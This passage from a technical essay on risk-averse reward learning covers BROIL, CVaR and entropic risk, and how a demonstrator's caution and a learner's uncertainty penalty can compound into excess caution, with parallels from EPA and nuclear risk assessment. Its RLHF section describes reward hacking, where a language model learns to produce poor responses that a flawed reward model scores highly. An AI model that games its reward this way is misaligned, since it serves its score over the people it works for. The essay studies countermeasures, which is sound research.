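where $R$ is the unknown reward function and the average and the CVaR are both taken over the posterior. In the basic version, which they call the robust objective, $\psi(\pi, R)$ is the average total reward that the plan would earn if $R$ were correct. This average already covers chance in the world, so the penalty depends only on reward uncertainty. For the courier's robot, that means it depends on the 4 and ignores the 3.

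The designer sets $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. The robot values the shortcut at 10 when $\lambda$ is 1, at 6.49 when it is 0.5, and at 2.98 when it is 0. It prefers the shortcut to the side street only when $\lambda$ is above about 0.57.

BROIL solves this as a linear program. Instead of choosing a plan directly, the program chooses how often the robot will be in each situation and take each action there, with constraints that keep these frequencies consistent with how the world works. Total reward under any one reward function is then just a weighted sum of the frequencies. The CVaR part would normally require sorting the results to find the worst ones, but it can also be written as a maximum:

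$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{10\%}(X) = \max_{\sigma}\left(\sigma - \frac{1}{0.1}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\max(\sigma - X,\, 0)\right]\right)$$

The program tries out a cut-off $\sigma$ and subtracts from it ten times the average shortfall below $\sigma$. With a finite sample of reward functions, adding one variable per function makes this expression linear too. A standard solver can then find the best frequencies, which convert back into a plan. Solving a grid of 3,600 locations took about two minutes on a laptop.

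The first study, which involved no human, modelled a factory whose machines pass through four stages of ageing. At each stage, the factory can replace parts or do nothing. Doing nothing has a low expected cost but a small chance of a very high one, and this chance grows as the machine ages. Brown and colleagues drew 2,000 reward functions from these assumptions and applied CVaR to the worst 1% (20 functions). The plan that maximised the average never replaced anything. The plan optimised only for the worst 1% always replaced parts at the last stage and sometimes did so at the two stages before it. Plans between these two had slightly lower average reward but did much better in the worst cases.

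In the second study, a robot saw one demonstration in a grid of white and red cells. The demonstrator crossed only white cells on the way to the exit, so the robot learned that red was probably worse, but not how much worse. It then had to plan from a corner the demonstration did not cover. Brown and colleagues drew 2,000 reward functions from the posterior and used the worst 5%. Even with $\lambda$ = 0, the robust objective sent the robot through one red cell, because white cells might also carry a penalty, and a long detour over white scores badly under reward functions where they do. Caution about an unknown reward therefore doesn't always mean avoiding the unfamiliar.

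BROIL beat two older methods in this study on both average and worst-case reward. However, Brown and colleagues scored all the plans on the same posterior that BROIL had optimised, and chose not to specify a true reward function. Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, give better evidence. They extended BROIL to continuous movement and measured what the robots did. In one task, a robot had to collect rubbish without entering a grey border, and had only three comparisons between demonstrated paths to learn from. With BROIL, it collected 8.4 pieces per episode, against 3.4 with the best rival method, and spent almost no time in the border. A rival designed to be cautious about chance outcomes collected 1.1 pieces, fewer than the ordinary method it was based on. This fits the view that caution about chance outcomes cannot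 replace caution about reward uncertainty, although BROIL also differed from this rival in other ways.

Another task from the same work shows that a posterior can be far from normal. The robot can cross a patch of ground that is worth 5 on average but has a 5% chance of being worth −500. The average of the worst 10% is −270. A normal distribution with the same mean and spread would give about −203, so a robot using the 1.755 multiplier here would be too optimistic.

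Javed and colleagues give little guidance on how to choose $\lambda$. They used 0.8 for the rubbish task, 0.3 for an Atari boxing game and 0.15 for a robot arm, and the first two were the best values they found for those tasks. Setting $\lambda$ to 0 made training unstable, and in one navigation task it gave worse results than 0.2, both on average and in the worst cases.

$\lambda$ reflects how dangerous the designer thinks the application is. Brown and colleagues chose not to match the demonstrator's attitude to risk, so a robot that watched a reckless courier can still drive carefully. But BROIL uses the usual risk-neutral human model, which leaves the demonstrator's caution in the learned rewards. A robot that watched the timid courier would therefore start from the revealed value of 4.73.

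### Pessimism in language model training

Developers of language models face a similar problem. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer. Training then pushes the language model towards responses that score well. The reward model mistakenly gives some poor responses high scores, and the language model tends to learn to produce them, which is one form of reward hacking.

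Pessimism counters it by lowering the score wherever the reward model is unsure. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies this when the language model answers a question. The language model writes several answers, the method subtracts a multiple of an uncertainty estimate from each answer's score, and the user gets the answer with the highest adjusted score.

A common way to estimate the uncertainty is to train several reward models and see how much they disagree. Designers have combined the scores of such an ensemble by taking the average, by taking the lowest, or by taking the average minus some multiple of the variance. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three from one formula. They imagine an adversary who can replace the posterior $p$ with a worse distribution $Q$ but pays a price for moving away from $p$. The price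 is $\beta$ times the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. The adversary's best choice leaves an effective reward of

$$\tilde{r} = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}_{p}\left[e^{-r/\beta}\right]$$

This is entropic risk applied to reward uncertainty. Here $\beta$ is the reciprocal of the $\beta$ in the earlier definition, so a smaller value means more caution. With a normal posterior, the formula gives the mean minus a penalty equal to the variance divided by $2\beta$. The courier's shortcut has a variance of 16, so $\beta$ = 1.14 gives the same penalty of 7.02 as the worst-10% rule. As $\beta$ grows, the formula approaches the plain average, because any change would lose the adversary more than it gained. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the formula approaches the lowest score in the ensemble.

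Hahami and colleagues warn that the variance rule can give a score lower than that of every reward model in the ensemble when the scores are not normally distributed and $\beta$ is small. Suppose the courier's robot has ten reward models. Eight score the shortcut at 12 and two score it at 2, so the mean is 10 and the variance is 16, as before.

| β | Exact formula | Mean minus variance/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
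| 20 | 9.56 | 9.60 |
| 5 | 7.88 | 8.40 |
| 1 | 3.61 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 2.80 | −6.00 |

In the last row, the variance rule makes the robot choose the main road over the shortcut, although the shortcut is better under all ten models. No weighting of the ten models could produce a score of −6. The exact formula never gives a score below 2, and neither does CVaR when the robot computes it directly from the ten scores.

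Even so, Hahami and colleagues recommend the variance rule as the default for small ensembles, because a handful of models provides too little information about the shape of the distribution to support a finer rule. With five models, even the variance estimate has a typical error of about 71%. Their work is a derivation without experiments, and they caution that the variance penalty is useful only if the variance tracks the reward model's real uncertainty. Disagreement within an ensemble may not track it. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites a 2022 study by Gleave and Irving in which disagreement was only weakly related to actual error, partly because all the reward models started from the same language model. When the models share a mistake, their scores are similar, so the penalty is small even though it should be large.

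Starting from a Bayesian argument with no adversary, Hahami and colleagues get a formula that adds the variance term instead of subtracting it. So uncertainty about the reward does not by itself imply caution, and the designer needs a separate reason to make the learner cautious, such as the danger of reward hacking.

RLHF usually includes a second safeguard, a KL penalty that lowers the language model's reward as it drifts from a reference model. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, tested how this penalty combines with a pessimistic reward model. They trained the reward model to give low scores to the responses an optimiser would pick, while still fitting the human comparisons. They then used it to train a small language model to summarise texts, with and without the KL penalty, and had another language model judge how often the summaries were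 better than human ones.

| Reward model | With KL penalty | Without KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 7.2% |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% | 40.8% |

Performance collapsed with neither the KL penalty nor the pessimistic reward model. Either safeguard alone prevented the collapse, but using both gave a result about 5 percentage points worse than using just one. Xu and colleagues call this over-pessimism. The KL penalty rules out good behaviour that lies far from the reference model, and with a pessimistic reward model it is no longer needed to prevent reward hacking. The size of the loss is uncertain because it comes from one task and one small model, with no margin of error. Both safeguards address the same weakness, though, so it is plausible that a system with both is held back twice for the same reason.

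### When the demonstrator's path becomes the baseline

The zero point of a reward function is set by convention. Moving it makes no difference to a planner that maximises the average, but it can change what a cautious planner does. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of two actions, with the zero point set so that the second scores 0 under every candidate reward function. A worst-case planner will then pick the second action unless the first is better under all of them. Of the reference points they tried for their robot, the average behaviour in the training environment worked best. Xu and colleagues also score responses relative to a reference model, which usually imitates the training data.

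BROIL has a second version, called baseline regret, that uses the demonstrator as the reference point. It replaces the plan's reward with its advantage over the demonstrator's:

$$\psi(\pi, R) = \rho(\pi, R) - \rho(\pi_E, R)$$

Here $\rho$ is average total reward and $\pi_E$ is the demonstrator's behaviour. In the study with red and white cells, this version avoided red completely at $\lambda$ = 0, while the robust objective took the shortcut through one red cell. Brown and colleagues explain that because the demonstrator visited only white cells, reward functions that would lead the robot into red ones count as riskier.

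This can make the method copy the demonstrator's caution, which it was not supposed to do. The demonstrator's own path has an advantage of exactly 0 under every reward function, so it carries no uncertainty and no penalty. Other paths generally do carry a penalty, because their advantage is uncertain. If the demonstrator chose a path out of fear, the robot will treat that path as the safe option. This argument follows from Brown and colleagues' formula, but they do not make it and did not test a risk-averse demonstrator.

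When the side street is open, the courier takes it, because it is a sure 7 and the courier, being risk-averse, values the shortcut at only 4.73. A risk-neutral colleague with the same values takes the shortcut, which is worth 10 on average. If the robot corrects perfectly for each person's attitude to risk, it ends up with the same posterior whichever of them it watches, with the shortcut at 10 give or take 4 and the side street at 7. The table gives the worst-10% score of each route under baseline regret.

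| Route | Baseline: courier on the side street | Baseline: colleague on the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | −4.02 | 0 |
| Side street | 0 | −10.02 |
| Main road | −7.00 | −17.02 |

When $\lambda = 0$, the robot copies whichever person it watched. The two people differ only in their attitude to risk, which the robot had already removed from its estimates. When $\lambda$ is above about 0.57, the robot takes the shortcut in both cases, because the baseline shifts every route's average by the same amount and cannot change how the routes rank.

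A designer might want the robot to stay close to the demonstrated route. The courier has used the side street without complaint, and following it protects the robot against anything that its reward function leaves out. Brown and colleagues cite earlier work in which regret was the better objective when a good baseline was available. But the robot copies the route without learning why the courier chose it. If the depot puts the forklift on a timetable, the courier will switch to the shortcut at once, while the robot will still treat the side street as the safe option until it sees new demonstrations.

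A demonstrator's avoidance can also increase the learner's penalty by leaving the learner with less data. In the experiment by Ellis and colleagues, the demonstrator kept almost entirely to asphalt to show a preference for roads over grass, and the training area had no mud. On a scale where 1 means complete ignorance, the robot's uncertainty was 0.974 for grass and 0.981 for mud. Because both were just under the 0.99 threshold, both terrains received their average weights, and grass got a better one than mud. With a stricter threshold of 0.95, both would have received the lowest weight, −2. The robot would then have treated grass, which the demonstrator knew and avoided, the same as mud, which was absent from the demonstrations.

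## How the two penalties combine, and when the total is too large

In this section the side street is closed, so the robot chooses only between the courier's shortcut through the yard and the main road, which scores 0. The shortcut scores 4.73 after the human penalty alone and 2.98 after the learner's penalty alone, so it beats the main road in either case. With both penalties, the robot may accept or reject the shortcut, depending on how the designer combines them.

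### Three totals for one shortcut

Suppose the robot has corrected perfectly for the courier's risk aversion and puts the shortcut's average value at 10. If the outcome risk (a standard deviation of 3) and the reward uncertainty (4) are independent, their variances add, and the combined standard deviation is √(3² + 4²) = 5. Under joint evaluation, the robot applies one CVaR to everything that could happen on the trip:

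$$10 - 1.755 \times 5 = 10 - 8.78 \approx 1.2$$

The robot takes the shortcut.

Under layered evaluation, the robot applies CVaR twice. For each value the average might have, it looks at the worst 10% of days, which costs 5.27. It then takes the worst 10% of the resulting scores across its posterior, which costs another 7.02:

$$10 - 5.27 - 7.02 \approx -2.3$$

The robot stays on the main road. It has penalized each uncertainty only once, but the total penalty is 40% larger than under joint evaluation, because layering adds the standard deviations (3 + 4 = 7) instead of the variances. The robot is preparing for a very bad day in a yard that it has also badly overrated, and the two rarely coincide. A single CVaR would subtract as much only if it averaged the worst 1.8% of results. The extra penalty from layering is largest, at 41%, when the two standard deviations are equal, and small when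 one is much larger than the other.

Double-counting starts with a robot that has not corrected for the courier's risk aversion and takes the revealed value of 4.73 for the average. If this robot simulates trips through the yard, forklift included, and applies CVaR to the combined spread, it gets

$$4.73 - 8.78 \approx -4.0$$

The forklift has already lowered the learned reward, and the planner then subtracts a second penalty for it. A single CVaR would have to average over about the worst 0.65% of results to be this cautious.

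More evidence corrects the excess caution caused by layering, but not that caused by double-counting. As the robot watches more trips, its reward uncertainty shrinks towards zero, and joint and layered evaluation both approach 4.73, the courier's own valuation. If the standard deviation falls with the square root of the number of trips, the layered robot starts using the shortcut after about 2.2 times as many trips. The double-counting robot's score approaches 10 − 2 × 5.27, or about −0.5, so it never uses the shortcut.

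The planner's design alone does not show which fault a system has. BROIL's robust objective penalises only reward uncertainty, and *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2019) defines a similar rule for uncertainty about how the world works, a CVaR over the average results under different models. With an uncorrected reward, a planner of this kind again gives 4.73 − 7.02 = −2.3. This is the layered total, with one of the layers in the reward rather than the planner. If a designer then upgrades to a planner that handles both kinds of uncertainty, the score falls to −4.0.

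### Layering under entropic risk

Entropic risk with β = 0.6 subtracts 0.3 times the variance. The penalty is 2.7 for the outcome risk and 4.8 for the reward uncertainty. These add up to 7.5, which is also the penalty on the combined variance of 25. Layered and joint evaluation therefore both give 2.5, and the robot takes the shortcut.

The two agree for other distributions as well. Let $\theta$ stand for the unknown reward function. Applying entropic risk first to the outcomes under each $\theta$, and then to the resulting scores, gives

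$$-\frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{-\beta \rho_\beta(X \mid \theta)}\right] = -\frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbb{E}\left[e^{-\beta X} \mid \theta\right]\right] = \rho_\beta(X)$$

The outer exponential cancels the inner logarithm, which leaves a single average over everything that can happen. This works only if both layers use the same β.

Double-counting still makes the robot too cautious. A courier with this attitude to risk has a revealed value of 7.3, and subtracting 7.5 gives −0.2, so the robot rejects the shortcut. The table compares the two risk measures.

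| Learned reward | Planner's penalty covers | CVaR, worst 10% | Entropic risk, β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| corrected | reward uncertainty only | 3.0 | 5.2 |
| corrected | both, jointly | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| corrected | both, in layers | −2.3 | 2.5 |
| uncorrected | reward uncertainty only | −2.3 | 2.5 |
| uncorrected | both, jointly | −4.0 | −0.2 |
| uncorrected | both, in layers | −7.5 | −0.2 |

Under entropic risk, the score depends only on how many times the system penalizes each uncertainty, while under CVaR it also depends on how the system groups the penalties. Entropic risk does not always penalize less than CVaR. With β = 1.17, which gives the same human penalty as the worst-10% rule, even joint evaluation scores the shortcut at −4.6.

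### Layers over time

A delivery round involves many decisions, and a planner can apply CVaR again at each one. Gagne and Dayan (2021), in *Two steps to risk sensitivity*, show how much caution this can add. Their agent can accept a sure loss of 4 or take a gamble that gains it 2 nine times out of ten. Otherwise, it enters a state from which three more unlucky outcomes, each with a probability of one in ten, lead to a loss of 5. The overall chance of losing 5 is one in 10,000.

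At every step, an agent using nested CVaR applies the worst-10% rule to the next step's scores. Just before the possible loss, the worst 10% of outcomes are all losses of 5, so the agent scores that position at −5. One step earlier, the worst 10% of outcomes all lead to that position, so the score is again −5, and the same happens at each step back to the start. The agent therefore accepts the sure loss of 4. A single CVaR over the whole gamble would value it at −0.005 or higher.

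A result in *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2021) helps to explain both this example and the courier's. CVaR at the worst 10% equals the average result when an adversary can make any outcome up to ten times as probable. The paper proves that if one CVaR covers both ignorance about the world and chance within it, the adversary can make both bad models of the world and bad luck more probable, but the two factors can multiply to no more than ten. If each layer applies its own CVaR, the adversary gets a new factor of ten in each. The limit is then 100 with two layers and 10,000 with the four in the gambling example, which is just enough to turn a one-in-10,000 loss into a certainty.

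Gagne and Dayan also simulated agents in a small grid, where the reward is 3 for reaching the goal, -2 for quitting and -15 for falling into a lava pit. Moves towards the goal are twice as likely to slip towards the pit as moves back. When every agent averages over the worst 18% of outcomes, the nested agent quits at the start, while an agent that applies a single CVaR from the start and sticks to its plan heads for the goal from every position. The difference disappears at 100%, where all versions use the plain average, and as the share approaches zero, where they all plan for the worst case.

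### Compounded conservatism in risk assessment

Environmental regulators faced the same problem decades earlier. To estimate the cancer risk from a chemical, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) combines uncertain estimates of emissions, exposure and potency. *The Perils of Prudence* (Nichols and Zeckhauser, 1986) criticised choosing a cautious value at every stage. If a risk is the product of five independent factors and the assessor sets each at twice its expected value, the estimate is 32 times too high. The paper also cites an analysis of perchloroethylene, a dry-cleaning fluid, that considered two possible values for each of three factors. The highest resulting risk estimate was 35,000 times the lowest, and standard procedure would have been to use the highest.

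*A Note on Compounded Conservatism* (Bogen, 1994) describes the general pattern. If an assessor sets several independent inputs at some upper percentile and multiplies them, the result lies at a higher percentile of the risk. For equally uncertain inputs with lognormal distributions (their logarithms follow the bell curve), two inputs at their 95th percentiles give the 99th percentile of the product, and three give about the 99.8th. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the reason is the same as for the courier's shortcut: setting every input high adds standard deviations, when the variances are what add.

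*Measures of Compounding Conservatism in Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (Cullen, 1994) examined five published simulation studies and found that conservatism compounded dramatically in some cases, while the effect was less notable in others. It measured compounding in two ways, by the percentile that the cautious estimate actually reaches and by the ratio of that estimate to the value at the intended percentile. This variation is expected, because compounding has little effect when one input accounts for most of the uncertainty.

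*The Magnitude of Compounding Conservatisms in Superfund Risk Assessments* (Burmaster and Harris, 1993) compares the EPA's methods with the agency's own target for cleaning up hazardous waste sites. The target allowed no more than 5 to 10% of the people potentially exposed to face a risk above the agency's goal. The paper argues that the EPA's guidance stacked cautious assumptions and so required far more protection than the target did. Similarly, a designer who asks for the worst 10% and gets the worst 1.8% has a more cautious system than intended.

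Viscusi, Hamilton and Dockins (1997), in *Conservative versus Mean Risk Assessments*, estimated the difference at 141 such sites. The EPA's cautious values gave risk estimates 27 times as high as mean values did. With mean values, clean-up would have been optional at more than 40% of the sites where it was required. Viscusi and colleagues changed only the values for contaminant concentration, length of exposure and ingestion rates, so correcting other cautious inputs might have widened the difference.

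The nuclear industry has a similar problem. In *Appropriate Conservatism in Safety Cases* (2015), the Safety Directors Forum, a group of senior executives from UK nuclear operators, gives the example of a radiation dose that depends on three inputs. If each input is ten times worse than its best estimate, the calculated dose is 1,000 times the best estimate. Suppose the inputs are independent and lognormal, and each has its best estimate as its median and ten times that as its 95th percentile. The 95th percentile of the dose is then only 54 times the best estimate. Jamali (2015), in *Achieving reasonable conservatism in nuclear safety analyses*, warns that analyses often drift to extreme caution faster than expert analysts intuitively expect.

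The National Academies' *The Case for "Plausible Conservatism" in Choosing and Altering Defaults*, an appendix that one member of a divided committee wrote to represent its more cautious side, offers a serious reply to these critics. Risks cannot fall below zero but can be very large, so the few largest possible values pull up the average. If a risk is uncertain by a factor of 10 in either direction, its average is 14 times its median, and its 90th percentile is only a little higher, at 19 times the median. When the uncertainty is great enough, even the 95th percentile falls below the average, and combining several such "cautious" values then underestimates the average risk.

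The mathematics is right, but for lognormal inputs the 95th percentile falls to the average only when the uncertainty reaches about a factor of 27 in either direction. The reply also does not apply to a planner that uses CVaR. The average of the worst results is never better than the average of all results, so each extra layer either adds caution or leaves it unchanged.

### How the human model changes the learner's penalty

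So far the courier's robot has had a fixed reward uncertainty of 4. That number comes from its posterior, which depends on the human model, so a wrong assumption about the courier can also change the learner's penalty. Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, prove this for the choice set, the part of the human model that lists everything the person can demonstrate. They imagine someone using a joystick to teach a robot arm to carry coffee. The person wants the cup upright but cannot avoid spilling at least three quarters of the coffee. If the robot assumes the person could have kept the cup level, it concludes that the person likes spilling.

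The proof assumes that people always demonstrate the best option in their choice set. A candidate reward function therefore remains possible after a demonstration only if no other option in the set scores higher under it. Adding options to the assumed set can rule out more candidates but cannot bring any back, so the posterior narrows or stays the same, and removing options has the opposite effect. A robot that overestimates the choice set is therefore too confident and, in the worst case, becomes certain of the wrong reward, while one that underestimates it is too unsure and, in the worst case, learns nothing.

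Jonnavittula and Losey recommend erring towards a small choice set because its worst case is less harmful. They call this approach risk-averse, meaning that the robot remains less certain than an ideal learner would. But if the robot also subtracts a penalty for uncertainty, a deliberately small choice set increases that penalty. Under joint evaluation, the courier's robot takes the shortcut only while its reward uncertainty is below 4.84. If a small choice set raised the uncertainty from 4 to 5, the score would fall from 1.2 to −0.2 and the robot would switch to the main road, even though neither penalty rule had changed.

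The noise setting τ in the human model has a similar effect. In that model, how often the courier takes the yard depends only on the ratio of the preference to τ, so a robot that assumes twice as much noise and has no strong prior beliefs will infer a preference twice as strong, with twice the standard deviation.

### Is extra caution cheap insurance?

A designer might accept all this and still keep the extra penalties, because too much caution is slightly inconvenient while too little can cause an accident. The National Academies appendix supports part of this argument, that it is rational to lean towards the less harmful of two errors. Its example is a traveller leaving for the airport who does not know whether the check-in queue will take no time or 20 minutes. She would be unwise to allow 10 minutes as a compromise, because arriving 10 minutes late is much worse than arriving 10 minutes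 early.

This is a good argument for a margin, but it also limits how large the margin should be. If each minute late is nine times as bad as each minute early, the traveller should leave early enough to be on time nine times out of ten. If a friend has already padded the estimate by that much, the traveller has no reason to pad it again. Similarly, unequal harms may justify a worst-10% rule for the courier's robot, but not the effective worst-0.65% rule that results from double-counting.

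By the courier's own valuation, which already includes the human penalty, the shortcut is worth 4.73 more than the main road, with a standard deviation of 4 from reward uncertainty. This leaves about a 12% chance that the courier would really be better off on the main road. A robot can insure the courier against that chance by refusing the shortcut. Averaged over the whole posterior, refusing saves the courier 0.23 per trip in the bad cases and forgoes 4.97 in the good ones, about 21 times as much. By comparison, Nichols and Zeckhauser's example of reasonable insurance is a homeowner who pays $200 to cover an expected loss of $100. The refusal would be easier to justify if a catastrophe in the yard were plausible, but a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 4 practically excludes one.

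Rigter and colleagues' 2021 experiments show how the downside of caution grows as an agent becomes more cautious. In one task, an agent starts with 10 units of money and can bet in six rounds of a game. It does not know the odds, but they are probably in its favour.

| Agent plans for | Average final money | Average of its worst 20% | Average of its worst 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| the plain average | 59.4 | 17.1 | 0.0 |
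| the worst 20% | 46.8 | 20.1 | 0.0 |
| the worst 3% | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

Planning for the worst 20% lowers the agent's average result by 12.5 and improves its worst 20% of games by 3. Planning for the worst 3% lowers the average by 49.4, and the agent practically stops betting. An agent that could not survive losing everything might reasonably accept that reduction, but it should be a deliberate decision. Two layers of CVaR at the worst 20% can be as strict as a single CVaR at the worst 4%, so a designer who wanted moderate caution could end up with an agent that hardly bets.

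The insurance argument also assumes that the cautious option is safe. Nichols and Zeckhauser describe a choice between two chemicals. Chemical A is known to cause cancer in one in 10,000 people per year of exposure. Chemical B is probably harmless, but there is a 5% chance that its risk is one in 1,000, so its average risk is one in 20,000. Someone who plans for the worst case chooses A, which doubles their chance of cancer compared with B. Risk aversion is no reason to choose A, because the possible outcomes with either chemical are cancer or no cancer, and only the probability differs.

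The courier's example avoids this problem by assuming the main road's value is known to be 0. A real main road has accidents too. If the robot knew their frequency well, it would subtract little for uncertainty about the main road, and a large penalty on the yard could push it onto the main road even if that route were more dangerous.

The Safety Directors Forum gives examples where over-caution can be "the enemy of safety". Overestimating the risk of an accident can lead to extra inspections, which expose maintenance workers to radiation, or can delay the dismantling of a hazardous plant. At one site, analysts overestimated the radiation from fuel on a ramp, and the operator installed an interlock to keep people out while fuel was there. When staff tested it with fuel, the door still opened because the radiation was too weak to trip the interlock or be a real concern.

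### Charging each uncertainty once

Both faults have the same remedy, which takes three steps.

1. List every source of uncertainty about the result, and note where the system already subtracts for it. The courier's list includes the forklift and the relative value of time and parcels. It also includes the courier's attitude to risk, because an error of 0.5 in the assumed number of standard deviations changes the inferred average by 1.5.
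2. Take out any penalty that is already in the inputs, so that the planner starts from the corrected 10 and not from the revealed 4.73.
3. Combine the remaining uncertainties into one distribution of results and apply one risk measure to it.

The third step does harm without the second, because joint evaluation of an uncorrected reward produces the score of −4.0. The second step is also the hardest, since it requires a good estimate of the human penalty.

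Rigter and colleagues tested the third step for uncertainty about how the world works. Their 2021 study also included an agent that replaced the unknown betting odds with their average and then planned for the worst 3% of chance outcomes. It ended with nothing in its worst 3% of games, while the agent that evaluated both uncertainties jointly kept its 10. Bad odds persist through every round, so losses cluster, and using the average odds underestimates how often this happens. Joint evaluation can therefore require more caution than a method that leaves out one of the uncertainties.

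In *One Risk to Rule Them All*, Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022) apply the idea to agents that learn from a fixed dataset. Their method, 1R2R, trains several models of the world, draws possible next states from all of them, and makes the bad ones more probable. For a single step with normal distributions, they derive a formula that adds the two variances under one square root. This formula gives the courier's 8.78.

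"One Risk to Rule Them All" compares 1R2R with two earlier methods, CODAC and ORAAC, which use separate techniques for chance and for lack of data. The scores below are averages over the worst 10% of runs in two simulated tasks.

| Method | Currency exchange | HIV treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 1R2R (joint) | 64.0 | 53.9 |
| CODAC (separate) | 67.6 | 26.7 |
| ORAAC (separate) | 0.0 | 0.5 |

Joint treatment did well in both tasks but was not the best in both, and the methods differ in other ways, so the comparison supports it only modestly. 1R2R also doesn't remove all layering, because it reapplies the risk measure at every time step. Rigter and colleagues chose this partly because it keeps the agent close to its data throughout.

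A single CVaR over the whole plan avoids those layers but makes it harder for the agent to stick to the plan. In another of Gagne and Dayan's examples, an agent plans to take a small gamble if it lands in an unlucky state, because this plan has the better CVaR when judged from the start. If the agent lands in that state and applies the same worst-10% rule again, the gamble looks too risky and it changes its mind. To stay consistent, the agent has to adjust the 10% as events unfold.

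The designer must also choose what period to evaluate. Over 250 trips, good and bad days in the yard largely cancel out, but a mistake about the shortcut's average value affects every trip. Evaluating the year's average jointly gives about 3.0 per trip instead of 1.2. A single trip is the right period if the courier minds each late delivery, and a year is right if only the yearly total matters.

There is a reasonable case for keeping two layers, because the courier lives with the outcome risk and the designer is responsible for what the robot does when it is unsure of the reward function. The robot would use the courier's attitude to risk to value the shortcut under each candidate reward function, then apply its own caution about which candidate is right. But the designer should choose the second penalty based on the total. With a human penalty of 5.27, setting the learner's penalty at the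 worst 45% brings the total to 8.78, the same as joint evaluation at the worst 10%.

Similarly, the Safety Directors Forum recommends that nuclear calculations use cautious values for typically two inputs and means for the rest. This is about right for four equally uncertain lognormal inputs, because setting two at the 95th percentile and two at the median gives exactly the 95th percentile of the product. Using means instead of medians gives a somewhat higher result. The Forum also warns against the opposite error, in which analysts cite the same safety margin for one new problem after another until it is used up.

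Literature searches found no experiment that measures both the human penalty and the learner's penalty in one system. Xu and colleagues measured the loss from combining two safeguards in language model training, and Rigter and colleagues measured the effects of joint caution about the world, but neither group used a risk-averse demonstrator. The case that the combined penalties can make reward learners too cautious therefore rests on arithmetic and on experience in other fields. The arithmetic is sound, but it is unknown how often real systems combine the two penalties and how much they lose by doing so.

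A direct test could use simulated demonstrators, with known values and a known attitude to risk, instead of human subjects. They would teach several robots, some that correct for risk aversion and some that do not, each with a joint or a layered planner. Varying the amount of data would help to tell the faults apart, since the extra caution from layering should fade as the robots see more choices, while the extra caution from double-counting should remain.

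## Why choices alone do not show whose caution it is

To remove the human penalty from a learned reward, the robot has to know what produced it. Until now the courier has known how often the forklift blocks the yard and has disliked the gamble. But a courier who is happy to gamble at known odds, and doesn't trust the figure for the forklift, can make the same choices. The difference matters because the robot may know the yard better than the courier does. Good records of the forklift don't change what the courier wants if the courier dislikes the risk itself, but a robot that has them has little reason to copy the caution of a courier who only doubts the odds.

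### Two attitudes, one formula

The confusion arises because a coherent risk measure is a worst-case average over a set of probability distributions. The full result is the representation theorem, which Singh and colleagues take from work in finance. For gambles with finitely many outcomes, a rule $\rho$ obeys the four axioms of coherence if and only if there is a compact, convex set $\mathcal{B}$ of probability distributions such that, for every gamble $X$,

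$$\rho(X) = \min_{q \in \mathcal{B}} \mathbb{E}_q[X]$$

Compact means roughly that the set is bounded and includes its edges, and convex means that it includes every mixture of its members. The theorem holds in both directions, so every coherent dislike of known risks is also a worst-case plan under unknown odds, and every such plan is also a coherent dislike of known risks.

In a version of the courier's yard with only two outcomes, the shortcut is worth 11 when the yard is clear and 1 when the forklift blocks it, which happens on 10% of days. The average is still 10 and the standard deviation is still 3.

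One courier knows that the chance is 10% and judges the yard by the average of its worst 16% of results. Blocked days make up 10 of those 16 percentage points and clear days the other 6, so the yard's value is (10 × 1 + 6 × 11)/16 = 4.75. (The worst-10% rule would give 1 here, because the worst tenth of days are all blocked. A milder rule is needed to stay near the earlier revealed value of 4.73.)

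Another courier doesn't mind known odds, but thinks the chance of a blockage could be anything from 0 to 62.5% and plans for the worst of these. That gives 0.375 × 11 + 0.625 × 1, which is also 4.75. The values match because the worst-16% rule lets an adversary make any outcome up to 1/0.16, or 6.25, times as probable, just as the worst-10% rule allows a factor of ten. This can raise the 10% chance of a blockage to 62.5%. The two couriers would also agree on every other bet about this forklift, whatever the stakes.

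Singh and colleagues use this equivalence deliberately. They assume that the demonstrator knows which events are possible but not how probable each one is, and they fit one set of distributions to cover both risk aversion and uncertainty about the probabilities. This approach is reasonable for predicting behaviour, and it worked well in their driving study. But nobody can tell from the fitted set whether their most cautious driver dreaded sudden braking or didn't know how rare it was.

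### People do treat unknown odds differently

A 1961 thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg suggests that the two attitudes don't always go together in people, which would make the equivalence a problem. In Singh and colleagues' description, Urn 1 holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and Urn 2 holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Most people prefer to draw from Urn 1 when a red ball pays $10, and they still prefer it when a black ball pays $10 instead.

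No single estimate of Urn 2 can justify both choices. Preferring Urn 1 when red pays implies a belief that Urn 2 is less than half red, and preferring it when black pays implies a belief that Urn 2 is less than half black. Changing how much the person values $10 doesn't help, since the prizes are the same in both urns. A set of distributions can explain both choices if the person judges each bet by its worst case. Someone who thinks Urn 2 could be anywhere from 40% to 60% red would then value either bet on it at $4 and either bet on Urn 1 at $5.

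Economists distinguish risk, where the odds are known, from ambiguity, where they are unknown. The two urns offer the same bet, with known odds in Urn 1 and unknown odds in Urn 2. What someone would pay for a draw from Urn 1 measures their attitude to risk, and how much less they would pay for a draw from Urn 2 measures their attitude to ambiguity. Ordinary demonstrations rarely include such a pair. The courier, for example, has only one yard and one level of knowledge about it.

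This also limits when a fitted set of distributions can be reused. A person's set for Urn 2 should shrink as balls are drawn from it, but there is no reason for their set for Urn 1 to shrink. If a robot fits a set to the courier's first week and keeps it for a year, it treats all of the courier's caution as the kind that doesn't shrink with experience.

### A very large risk aversion, reread as doubt

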